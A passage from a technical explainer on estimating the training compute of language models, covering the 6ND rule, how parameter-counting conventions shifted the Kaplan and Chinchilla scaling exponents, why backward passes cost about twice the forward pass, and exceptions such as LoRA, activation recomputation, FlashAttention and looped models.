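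Kaplan and colleagues left the attention term out of their training estimates. They say it is relatively small when d is greater than n/12. But the attention term equals the weight term when d is n/12, so the width d must be many times larger than that before the attention term can safely be ignored. Most of their models met this stricter condition.

### Active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the count should use only the active parameters, those that take part in processing a given token.

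Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active. Of its 52 layers, 49 have 256 experts each in place of a single feed-forward block. Each expert consists of three 5,120-by-2,560 matrices, with 39.3 million weights in total. In each of these layers, a small "router" matrix scores the experts for each token and selects eight. The 49 layers store 493 billion expert weights but use only 15.4 billion per token. The other 8 billion active parameters are in the attention blocks, the three ordinary layers, the routers and the vocabulary tables.

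Applying the 2N rule to all of Beam's parameters would give a trillion FLOPs per token, 21 times the 46.8 billion that its 23.4 billion active parameters give. Rebuilding the active count from the model's dimensions shows that it includes 0.78 billion parameters for the input embedding table, which involves only a lookup. Excluding them lowers the estimate to 45.3 billion FLOPs. Beam has almost three times as many parameters as the GPT-3-sized model, but its weights take less than a seventh as many FLOPs per token.

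Beam also limits attention to a window of 512 tokens in five out of every six layers. In the rest, a token can attend to all earlier tokens. If nine of the 52 layers have no window, attention comes to about 2.4 billion FLOPs per token, or 5 percent of the weight term, in the 16,384-token sequences that Reflection used for most of training. If no layer had a window, it would be 23 percent. Applying the formula with 4Lnd without accounting for the windows or the mask would give an even higher figure.

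### How the count affected a scaling law

Errors of a few percent hardly matter when a forecaster compares runs that differ a thousandfold, but they matter more when researchers fit a trend, because an error that changes with model size also changes the slope. *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows how quickly the error can change. For models with the same ratio of width to depth, attention's share relative to 2N is inversely proportional to the cube root of N, and the output layer's share is inversely proportional to the square of that root. Making a model 1,000 times smaller therefore makes attention's share 10 times as large and the output layer's share 100 times as large.

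This affected one of the best-known disagreements in the field. With a fixed amount of compute C, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it grows in proportion to C^0.50, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to test the result. Given 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times more data, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold. Several developers followed Kaplan's law, and their models turned out to be too large for their training data.

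Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters from N because this gave a more consistent trend across models of different depths. In many models, the same table serves as both the input embedding and the output layer. Porian and colleagues suggest this may be why Kaplan and colleagues also left out the output layer's arithmetic. Unlike the input embedding, which is a lookup, the output layer is a full matrix product.

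In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, which has three layers of width 96, the output layer has 4.84 million of the 5.17 million weights used in matrix products. Omitting the output layer lowers the count by 93.5 percent in this model and by 8.4 percent in their largest model, which has 902 million weights.

A simplified calculation shows how leaving out the output layer changes the exponent. From the smallest of these models to the largest, N grows 174-fold with the output layer and 2,495-fold without it. Suppose the best amount of data, D, is proportional to the full N, so it also grows 174-fold. With the full count, N × D grows about 30,000-fold and the exponent is 0.50. Without the output layer, it grows about 435,000-fold and the exponent is log 2,495 / log 435,000, or 0.60, for the same models and data. The real effect can be larger, because changing the definition of compute also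 changes which model looks best for a given budget.

Porian and colleagues tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs on two text datasets. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' method and then corrected one thing after another:

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
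| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Other settings tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are close to 0.88, Kaplan and colleagues' result before they adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their large batches. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model, so small models needed extra data to get past it. Correcting the way the learning rate falls later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

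Counting the output layer closed 48 percent of the gap on one dataset and 38 percent on the other. These shares depend on the order of the corrections, so they are not exact measures of the count's importance. Including attention hardly affected the exponents, because it increased every model's effective size by a similar proportion, between 10 and 21 percent, which barely changes the slope.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula and worked out what it would predict if only non-embedding parameters were counted. From the Chinchilla models, they estimated that the total number of parameters is about N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters and the second term is the embeddings. The two terms are equal when N is around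 10 million. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model had only 768 non-embedding parameters, and extrapolating the formula to that size puts 99.8 percent of the total in the embeddings.

Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the loss formula they used. The underlying relationship is a curve, and a straight line fitted to the small models is steeper than one fitted to large models. They also trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

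Pearce and Song attribute more of the disagreement to the count than Porian and colleagues do. This is partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88 and had a wider gap to explain. Porian and colleagues' experiments used about 1,000 times more compute and show that the training settings have a separate effect, so their explanation, which combines the count and the training settings, is better supported.

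Estimates of how loss scales with compute also disagree. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss scales as C^−0.057, while the Chinchilla results imply an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part of the loss that training can remove. When Pearce and Song fitted the simulated data without subtracting the irreducible part, and again left out the embeddings, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069.

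Later studies have mostly confirmed that it matters which parameters N includes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the best model size and the best amount of data grow at almost the same rate when N includes embeddings. Without them, the exponent for model size was 0.742. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) tested three counting conventions on networks that imitate the brief pulses of biological neurons. The exponent was 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 with only the parameters used in matrix products, and 0.56 with all parameters. All three fitted the data equally well, so the fit could not show which was right. Counting all parameters gave the exponent closest to Chinchilla's 0.50, but it does not track the arithmetic most closely, because it includes parameters that the model only looks up.

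*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, found that leaving the embeddings out of the FLOP count had very little effect on its fits. But leaving them out of the model size N changed the results substantially for Porian and colleagues' models, and the predictions diverged further at larger scales. This suggests that much of the discrepancy comes from how model size is defined, even when the FLOP count is right.

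Researchers still disagree about which definition to use. Pearce and Song recommend total parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that non-embedding parameters give a tighter fit. It avoids the bias by fixing the ratio of width to depth and calculating compute separately, including attention and the output layer. Its exponents agree with Hoffmann and colleagues'. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek got its best predictions for large models from a measure that includes attention but excludes the output layer.

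The choice of counting formula can also affect results for newer types of model. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted its scaling laws once with six FLOPs per parameter and once with a more detailed formula. The coefficients differed significantly because the simpler rule consistently underestimated the FLOPs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), however, perturbed the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that its guidance on model size and data still held.

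## Why the backward pass costs about twice the forward pass

Training a layer takes three matrix products of the same size. The forward pass computes one and the backward pass computes the other two.

### One layer

Take a fully connected layer with A inputs and B outputs, and a batch of b tokens. The inputs form a matrix X with b rows and A columns, and the weights form a matrix W with A rows and B columns. The layer computes

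**Y = XW**

which takes 2bAB FLOPs by the 2mnp rule. Many texts put one token in each column instead of each row and write Y = WX, but the counts are the same.

When the backward pass reaches this layer, it has already computed G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. It then uses G to compute the gradient with respect to W, to update the weights, and the gradient with respect to X, to continue the backward pass through the layer below, whose output is X.

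For a single token, output j is y_j = x_1w_1j + … + x_Aw_Aj. Raising the weight w_ij slightly raises y_j by x_i times as much, so the weight's gradient is x_i times g_j, the gradient for that output. The computer adds this up over all the tokens in the batch. Raising the input x_i changes all B outputs, each in proportion to a different weight, so the gradient for x_i is the sum of w_ij × g_j over the outputs. Both calculations are matrix products:

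```
gradient for W = Xᵀ G      (A × b) times (b × B)      2bAB FLOPs
gradient for X = G Wᵀ      (b × B) times (B × A)      2bAB FLOPs
```

The small T means the matrix has its rows and columns swapped, which takes no arithmetic. All three products involve the same dimensions, A, B and b, in a different order, so they take the same number of FLOPs. The backward pass takes 4bAB FLOPs in total, so the backward-forward ratio is 2.

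In the second layer of the small network from the first section, the forward pass took two multiplications. The backward pass took four, two for the gradients of the weights and two for the gradients of the inputs.

The same reasoning applies to each multiply-accumulate separately. The forward pass multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to an output. The backward pass multiplies the output's gradient by the input and adds the product to the weight's gradient. It also multiplies the output's gradient by the weight and adds that product to the input's gradient. The ratio is therefore also 2 for a convolution, even though each weight is used in thousands of multiply-accumulates per image.

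Attention has the same ratio, although its scores and averages involve no weights. The scores are products of queries and keys, and the backward pass computes gradients for both. Attention therefore adds 4Lnd FLOPs per token to the forward pass and 12Lnd to training as a whole, which is the attention term in the PaLM formula.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a short version of this argument and multiplies the compute of the forward pass by three to estimate the training compute of image classifiers. Its results don't depend much on the exact factor, because it measures every model's compute relative to AlexNet's, so an error in the factor would matter only if it differed between models.

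### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

Each weight takes two FLOPs per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If a model uses N parameters for each token and trains on D tokens, the total is

**C ≈ 6ND**

Kaplan and colleagues popularised this estimate, writing D as the batch size times the number of training steps. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Training a model of that size on the 131 billion tokens of their standard run would take 6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 1.31 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 14 petaflop/s-days.

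The rule inherits the 2N rule's limits on attention, inactive parameters and lookup tables.

The same number follows from measurements that Hestness and colleagues published a year earlier. Their character-level model took 900 FLOPs per parameter for sequences of 150 characters, and their word-level model took 481 for sequences of 80 words, so both took about six per parameter for each character or word. They profiled whole training steps, including the backward pass, instead of tripling a forward count.

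Their speech recogniser ran for 300 steps but took only 775 FLOPs per parameter, or 2.6 per step, which appears to break the rule. This is probably because it pools neighbouring steps between layers, so the later layers process a much shorter sequence and use their weights fewer than 300 times. The backward pass can still take twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass in such a network, but 300 is too high a value for D.

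### The first layer and the weight update

The ratio is 2 only for layers that have to pass a gradient further back. The first layer's input X is the data, which training does not adjust, so the backward pass can skip the gradient for X and that layer's ratio is 1.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla included this exception in a 2021 analysis for Epoch AI. They also counted the weight update as part of the backward pass. Their formula for the backward-forward ratio is

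**(F₁ + 2F₂ + U) / (F₁ + F₂)**

where F₁ is the forward FLOPs of the first layer for one batch, F₂ is the forward FLOPs of all the other layers, and U is the FLOPs of the weight update. With stochastic gradient descent, U is two FLOPs per weight. It does not depend on the batch size, because there is only one update per batch.

For a fully connected network, the formula simplifies to

**1 + s + 1/b**

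where s is the share of the forward FLOPs that lies outside the first layer and b is the batch size. The 1 is for the gradients of the weights, s is for the gradients that pass from layer to layer, and 1/b is for the update. The small network in the first section has two of its six weights outside the first layer and a batch of one, so its ratio is 1 + 1/3 + 1, or 2.33.

The simplified formula also explains the range of 1:1 to 3:1 that Hobbhahn and Sevilla give:

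| | Large batch | Batch of one |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the work in the first layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Nearly all the work in other layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

Ratios above 2 come entirely from the update. An analyst who counts the update separately would get a range of 1:1 to 2:1.

Two of their test networks come close to all four corners of this table. LinearNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and connects them to a layer of 4,096 units, followed by layers of 128 and 10. Its first layer has 99.9 percent of its 617 million weights. OneNet has the same layers but takes a single number as input, so its first layer has just 4,096 of about 530,000 weights. They also tested a small convolutional network. Applying the formula to their code gives these ratios:

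| Network | s | Batch of 1 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearNet | 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| OneNet | 0.992 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.571 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

LinearNet's ratio of 2.00 for a batch of one is a coincidence. The network passes almost no gradients between layers, but the update happens to take as many operations as a forward pass. With a batch of 256, the update takes 256 times fewer operations relative to the rest, and the ratio falls to 1.

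OneNet's ratio of 2.99 depends on the rounding in the 2mnp rule. With a batch of one, the gradient for each weight is a single product with nothing to add, so it takes one FLOP instead of two, and an exact count gives a ratio of about 2.5. The difference disappears with larger batches, where nearly every multiplication comes with an addition.

The batch size has no visible effect on the convolutional network's backward-to-forward ratio. The network uses each weight hundreds or thousands of times per image but updates it only once per batch, so the update takes less than 0.1 percent as many operations as the forward pass, even for a single image. The ratio is below 2 because the network has only two convolutions, and the first accounts for 43 percent of the operations.

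Adding layers reduces the first layer's share of the computation. In another experiment, Hobbhahn and Sevilla inserted more convolutions into a similar network and saw the backward-to-forward ratio rise towards 2. By their formula, it would be 1.57 without the extra layers, 1.86 with ten and 1.98 with a hundred. Most real image classifiers are deep enough for the ratio to be close to 2. The version of ResNet in OpenAI's estimate takes 11.4 billion multiply-accumulates per image. The first layer accounts for about 118 million of these, or 1 percent, so the network's ratio is 1.99.

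Language models don't normally get this small discount, because the embedding table sits below the first Transformer layer and its entries are trained parameters. The backward pass therefore has to carry the gradient through the first layer's matrices to reach the table. The lookup takes no FLOPs in the forward pass, so every matrix product in the model takes twice as many FLOPs in the backward pass as in the forward pass.

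### Adam and other optimisers

Most large models are trained with more complex update rules than stochastic gradient descent. Adam, which Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It corrects both averages for having started at zero, then divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square to set the size of the step.

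Hobbhahn and Sevilla count about 18 FLOPs per parameter for this: three for the average gradient, four for the average square, three for each correction and five for the final step. The number depends on the program. For example, the corrections use the same constants for every weight, so a program that calculates those constants once per step needs only about 14.

If the update takes u FLOPs per weight, the ratio for a fully connected network becomes 1 + s + u/(2b), where b is the batch size. With Adam, OneNet's ratio is about 11 for a batch of one, far above the range of 1:1 to 3:1, but 2.03 for a batch of 256.

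For a language model trained on batches of b tokens, the forward and backward passes together take 6b FLOPs per parameter per step. Adam takes 18, which is 3/b times as many. This ratio is 1 percent for a batch of 300 tokens and about 0.0006 percent for the batches of 524,288 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used.

Adam's relative overhead is larger in mixture-of-experts models because it keeps averages for all the parameters, while the forward and backward passes use only the active ones. The overhead for a model with Beam's proportions would be 21 times that of a dense model, but still under 0.01 percent with a batch of a million tokens.

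### What the profiler measured

Counting the operations in a backward pass is harder in practice than counting those in a forward pass. Hobbhahn ran 13 image classifiers on an NVIDIA P100 in an earlier study of how much of a chip's peak speed training achieves. Four common tools gave similar counts for the forward pass, but none covered the backward pass. An NVIDIA profiler that did cover it made several kinds of error.

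The FLOPs per image should be the same for any batch size, but the profiler's count varied for some networks. Hobbhahn looked at individual operations and found that the profiler sometimes recorded zero FLOPs for an operation that had clearly taken place, and sometimes counted one operation repeatedly. For VGG13, it counted one forward-pass operation 16 times.

Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but could not restore the missing operations. In the cleaned data, convolutions and fully connected layers had a backward-to-forward ratio of 2:1, while ReLU, pooling and dropout (which randomly switches off activations during training) had a ratio of 1:1. Convolutions and fully connected layers do nearly all the arithmetic, so most of the networks had an overall ratio near 2:1.

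The exceptions were MobileNet and EfficientNet, which were designed to need little computation. Hobbhahn assumed that the profiler miscounted their "inverted bottleneck" blocks, which widen the data to more channels, process each channel separately and then narrow it again. This is plausible because the blocks consist of convolutions, and by the multiply-accumulate argument they should behave like any others. But the study did not check this by counting the blocks' operations another way.

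Hobbhahn and Sevilla then used NVIDIA's profiler to test their formula. In their small networks, the backward-to-forward ratio was 1:1 in the first layer and 2:1 in the others, as predicted. OneNet's overall ratio was close to 3:1 with a batch size of one and fell towards 2:1 as the batch grew, while LinearNet's fell towards 1:1. They had to correct these data too, removing operations they believed the profiler had counted twice and adding the multiplication by the learning rate, which it had left out.

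Their measurements of several ResNets deviated somewhat from 2:1, and they again suspected missing operations. An operation missing from the forward pass makes the ratio too high, and one missing from the backward pass makes it too low. They could not completely rule out a mistake.

The results for individual layers are good evidence that software performs the two products in the derivation. The ratios for whole networks are weaker evidence, because undercounting has to explain every result that doesn't fit. Baidu's 900 FLOPs per parameter is a useful check, since it came from a different profiler and a different type of network.

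### The cheap gradient principle

There is also a general theorem about how much computation a gradient takes, and it applies to far more than neural networks. Without backpropagation, an obvious way to find the gradient of a function with n inputs is to change each input slightly and see how the result changes. This takes n + 1 evaluations and gives only an approximation. For a model the size of GPT-3, a single gradient would require 174 billion forward passes.

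Working backwards from the result gives the exact gradient in a small multiple of the operations needed to compute the function, however many inputs there are. Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. Several people discovered the method independently. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) reports that Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, recounts that another version appeared in Russian in 1984.

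The best-known theorem is by Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*. (This is the same Strassen who found the faster method of matrix multiplication.) Suppose that a program computes a function with A additions or subtractions, S multiplications by constants, and M other multiplications or divisions. Then another program can compute the function *and* all its partial derivatives with

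- 2A + M additions or subtractions
- 2S multiplications by constants
- 3M other multiplications or divisions.

The constant in the theorem depends on which operations count. If only the M operations count, and not additions or multiplications by constants, the total is at most three times the function's own count. If every operation counts equally, the total is 2A + 2S + 4M, which is at most four times A + S + M. Both totals include evaluating the function, so the gradient alone takes at most twice as many operations as the function in the first case and three times as many in the second.

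A matrix product has almost equal numbers of additions and multiplications. Setting A = M and S = 0 gives 2M operations for the function and 6M for the function and its gradient together, three times as many. The backward pass therefore takes 4M operations, twice as many as the forward pass, which matches the derivation for a single layer.

Matrix products stay below the maximum ratio of four because backpropagating through an addition requires no arithmetic. If a total is the sum of many products, a small increase in any one of them raises the total by the same amount. Each product therefore has the same gradient as the total, and the computer can reuse that number. Each multiplication, however, leads to two multiplications and two additions in the backward pass. The forward pass has one multiplication and one addition per product, so the ratio is four to two. If the forward pass consisted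 only of multiplications, the ratio would be higher.

Many later works give the constant as five. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, proved that bound for his own version of the method. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) attributes a constant of five to Baur and Strassen, but their paper gives constants of three and four. Five comes from a simpler way of counting, which Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) set out in detail in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*. An operation with two inputs counts as one unit in the forward pass. For each input, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the operation's slope and adds the product to a running total, which makes another four units. The bound includes the multiplications even for an addition, where they are unnecessary because both slopes are 1.

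Baur and Strassen's proof covers functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Neural networks also use functions such as ReLU, which is not built from these operations. ReLU has no well-defined slope at zero, so software picks a value there. Bolte and colleagues showed that the bound of five still holds for programs that do this. By their count, the constant is three for ReLU and exponentials, and four for logarithms.

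The principle depends on the function having a single output. In Griewank's example, finding all the derivatives of a function with m outputs can take work proportional to m. The principle applies to training because the loss is one number, even when the network produces a probability for each of 50,000 tokens.

For forecasting, the most useful part of the theorem is that the bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so making a network larger can't by itself make its gradients require disproportionately more computation. The theorem gives only an upper bound of four or five. The factor of three arises because networks consist mostly of matrix products and training needs the gradients for both matrices in nearly every one. A method that freezes some of the weights or repeats part of the forward pass has a different ratio.

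### A paper that assumed one to one

Not all published totals use a factor of three. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced a language model that learns by detecting which words in a text another model has replaced. Their main claim was that this takes less compute than earlier methods, so they estimated the training FLOPs of ELECTRA and its competitors, assuming that the backward pass takes as many FLOPs as the forward pass, which gives a factor of two.

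They acknowledged that this was not exactly right for some operations, such as the loss, but wrote that the two passes "really are the same for matrix-multiplies", which account for most of the computation. Each product in the backward pass does take as many FLOPs as the forward product. But training needs two of them, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the inputs, so the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. Treating the passes as equal gives a total of 4ND FLOPs for training, whereas Kaplan and colleagues published 6ND the same year.

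The paper's figures for BERT-Base confirm that the totals use this assumption. Processing 128 tokens takes 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, or about 227 million per token. Training used 512-token sequences, which add about 14 million FLOPs per token for attention. With 256 sequences per batch and a million steps, the forward passes take 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Doubling this gives 6.3 × 10¹⁹, close to the published 6.4 × 10¹⁹, while tripling it would give 9.5 × 10¹⁹.

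A ratio of 2:1 therefore raises all the paper's training totals by half:

| Model | Published total | Total at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.85 × 10²⁰ |
| ELECTRA, longest run | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 4.65 × 10²¹ |

Clark and colleagues also counted the embedding lookup as a full matrix product, which has the opposite effect and inflates the total. BERT-Large has 24 layers of width 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so the lookup adds 61 million FLOPs per token to a forward pass of about 650 million. Leaving it out lowers the corrected total to about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

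Correcting the backward pass doesn't change the paper's comparisons. The paper claims that ELECTRA matched two competitors, RoBERTa and XLNet, with less than a quarter of their compute, and multiplying every total by 1.5 leaves that fraction unchanged. The error matters when someone compares a figure from the paper with totals from elsewhere that use a factor of three. The published figure for BERT-Large, for example, is a third lower than it would be with that factor.

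## Training methods for which the ratio is not two to one

Clark and colleagues assumed a 1:1 ratio of backward to forward FLOPs, which was wrong for ELECTRA but is about right for methods that skip one of the two matrix products in the backward pass. Other methods repeat part of the forward pass, which raises the ratio above 2, or send gradients through only part of the network. Each product with a weight matrix takes two FLOPs per parameter per token, so counting the products gives the total.

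### Frozen weights and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to W. If W is d-by-d, the adapter's matrices are d-by-R and R-by-d, where the rank R is often only 8 or 16.

When only the adapters are trained, the forward pass still multiplies the input by the frozen weight matrix W. The backward pass still multiplies the output's gradient by W, because the adapters in earlier layers need the result, but it can skip the gradient for W itself. That leaves two large products instead of three, which gives a backward-to-forward ratio of about 1:1 and four FLOPs per parameter per token.

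The adapters add little computation. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts 2d² + 6dR multiply-accumulates per token for a d × d matrix with a rank-R adapter, against 3d² for full fine-tuning. With d = 4,096, the adapted matrix takes 4.05 FLOPs per frozen parameter at R = 16 and 4.75 at R = 256.

This count omits attention, where freezing saves nothing because the products involve no weights. If all pairs of tokens are counted, LoRA on the GPT-3-sized model from the section on the forward pass takes 68 percent as many FLOPs as full fine-tuning at a context of 2,048 tokens, and 88 percent at 131,072 tokens.

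Recent papers count LoRA's backward pass differently. *DATE-LM* (2025) treats it as equal to the forward pass, and *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) likewise finds that freezing a weight matrix W removes only the computation of W's own gradient. But *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) sets the backward pass at twice the forward FLOPs of the adapters alone. This gives a total of barely more than two FLOPs per parameter, about half the correct figure, because the gradient has to pass through the frozen matrices to reach the lower adapters. The count would be right only if all the adapters were at the very top of the network.

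*LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) provides a rough check. Ko fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with a related method that trains selected columns of each matrix instead of adding adapters. This method also needs about four FLOPs per parameter when every layer is trained. If the lower half of the layers has nothing to train, the backward pass can stop halfway, and the total falls to three. If only the lowest quarter has nothing to train, the total is 3.5. By these counts, training should take 75 and 87.5 percent of the original time, and Ko measured 71 and 87 percent. Training the top three-quarters barely changed the score on a test of general knowledge, but training only the top half lowered it from 52 to 47.

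LoRA's saving in operations doesn't always shorten the running time. On an NVIDIA A100, a training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 512-token sequences took 177 milliseconds with full fine-tuning and 222 milliseconds with LoRA. Ko attributes the slowdown to the adapters' small matrix products, which the chip runs one after another. *LoRAFusion* (2025) attributes LoRA's slowdown mainly to reading and writing large activation arrays again for the adapters, since changing the rank made little difference.

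A method that uses less compute per step saves compute overall only if it doesn't need many more steps. On small and medium-sized datasets, Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, so it reduced total compute by nearly a third. LoRA learned less efficiently when the dataset held more information than the adapters could store, and in some settings it also did worse with large batches.

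### Activation recomputation

The activations that training keeps for the backward pass can take up more memory than the chips have. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate that a layer needs

**nd(34 + 5an/d) bytes**

for a sequence of n tokens, where d is the width and a is the number of attention heads. For GPT-3, with 96 heads, the bracket is 34 + 80 = 114. All 96 layers then need about 275 gigabytes for a single sequence, while an A100 holds at most 80.

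Activation recomputation, also called checkpointing, saves only some of the activations and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. The common "full" version saves each layer's input, which takes 2·n·d bytes per layer and lowers GPT-3's total to 4.8 gigabytes. *Know What You Need* (2026) describes the repeated work as a second forward pass that starts from the saved activations.

With recomputation, each weight matrix takes part in four products: the forward product, its repeat, and the two gradient products. The hardware therefore performs **eight FLOPs per parameter per token**, a third more than without recomputation. The ratio is 3:1 if the repeat is counted as part of the backward pass. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models that simulate the physical world, also gives an increase of roughly 33 percent for its default setting.

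The algorithmic count stays at six because the repeated products only recompute numbers the program already had. Korthikanti and colleagues call this count model FLOPs, and call the total that includes the repeated products hardware FLOPs. The distinction matters when measuring how well a training run uses its chips.

LoRA with full recomputation takes six hardware FLOPs per parameter per token: two for the forward product, two for repeating it and two for the gradient of the input. The 6ND rule therefore happens to give the right hardware total for this combination.

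Repeating the whole forward pass is usually unnecessary. In ordinary attention, the arrays with an entry for every pair of tokens are large but take relatively few FLOPs to rebuild. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore proposed *selective* recomputation, which repeats only the scores, the softmax and the weighted average. This saves 70 percent of the activation memory for GPT-3 and 65 percent for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters.

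The paper gives the extra FLOPs as 2.7 percent for GPT-3 and 1.6 percent for MT-NLG, but these figures are about three times too high. The text describes two repeated products per layer, which take 4nd FLOPs per token, but the formula for hardware FLOPs adds 12nd. The correct increases are about 0.9 and 0.5 percent.

Korthikanti and colleagues also timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model:

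| | Forward (ms) | Backward (ms) | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 7.7 | 11.9 | – |
| Full recomputation | 7.7 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Selective recomputation | 7.7 | 13.2 | 7% |

Full recomputation added 39 percent to the time, instead of the 33 percent implied by a two-to-one ratio, because the ordinary backward pass took only 1.5 times as long as the forward pass. The software computed weight gradients while the chips were exchanging data, so some of the communication added no time. Selective recomputation added 7 percent to the time but, by the corrected count, only 1.8 percent to the FLOPs, probably because the repeated steps move large arrays and do little arithmetic on them. With a second memory-saving technique, the overhead fell to 2 percent for models with 530 billion and one trillion parameters.

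Which operations to recompute depends on the model. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) recomputed activation functions and normalisation layers, which involve no matrix products, and halved the memory for each block with no loss of speed. Cosmos 3 first saves the results that avoid the most recomputation FLOPs per byte of memory. These are mostly attention outputs, which Korthikanti and colleagues recompute instead. The two choices are consistent if the software never stores the large score arrays and the context is long, because an attention output is then small but takes many FLOPs to compute.

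### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention without storing the full array of scores. It processes queries, keys and values in small blocks in the chip's fast memory, so its memory use grows in proportion to the context length rather than the square of that length.

The forward pass has two matrix products and the backward pass has five, including the repeated scores that PyTorch's formula also counts:

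| Product | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from queries and keys | 1 | 1 (repeat) |
| Weighted average of values | 1 | – |
| Gradients for values and attention weights | – | 2 |
| Gradients for queries and keys | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **2** | **5** |

The ratio of backward to forward FLOPs is 2.5:1 if the repeated computation is counted and 2:1 if it is not. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) uses both ratios. It multiplies the forward FLOPs by 2.5 when reporting the speed of the attention program alone. When reporting the speed of training a whole model, it uses the PaLM formula's attention term, 12Lnd per token, which leaves out the repeated computation.

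Later work keeps the same structure. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) splits the factor of 2.5 into 2.0 for gradients and 0.5 for recomputation. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), which adapts the method to recent NVIDIA chips, describes a backward pass that still has five matrix products.

Deng, Fan and Li (2026), in *LazyFlash*, measured 547 milliseconds for the forward pass of FlashAttention-2 and 1,430 for the backward pass, a ratio of 2.6. This ratio is consistent with the operation count but doesn't prove it, because the two passes can run at different speeds. The paper's method skips blocks whose gradients are small and scales up the rest to compensate. It cut the backward pass to 507 milliseconds, less than the forward pass, and the model scored slightly higher on a long-context test (30.2 against 29.6).

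For a whole model, recomputing the attention scores matters only at long contexts. FlashAttention can skip most of the masked pairs, so the count should include only each token's pairs with earlier tokens. Counted this way, the recomputation adds 0.2 percent to the GPT-3-sized model's training FLOPs at a context of 2,048 tokens and 8 percent at 131,072. The overall backward-forward ratio rises from 2.01 to 2.24 between those two lengths.

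### Looped models

Some language models run the same layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a core block of four layers runs r times, and two more layers produce the prediction. During training, r varied at random around a mean of 32, but the backward pass went through only the last 8 iterations.

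Every iteration takes two FLOPs per core parameter in the forward pass, and each of the last k takes four more in the backward pass. For the core block, this gives

```
backward-forward ratio              = 4k / 2r  = 2k/r = 0.5
FLOPs per core parameter per token  = 2r + 4k  = 64 + 32 = 96
```

Backpropagating through all 32 iterations would take 192.

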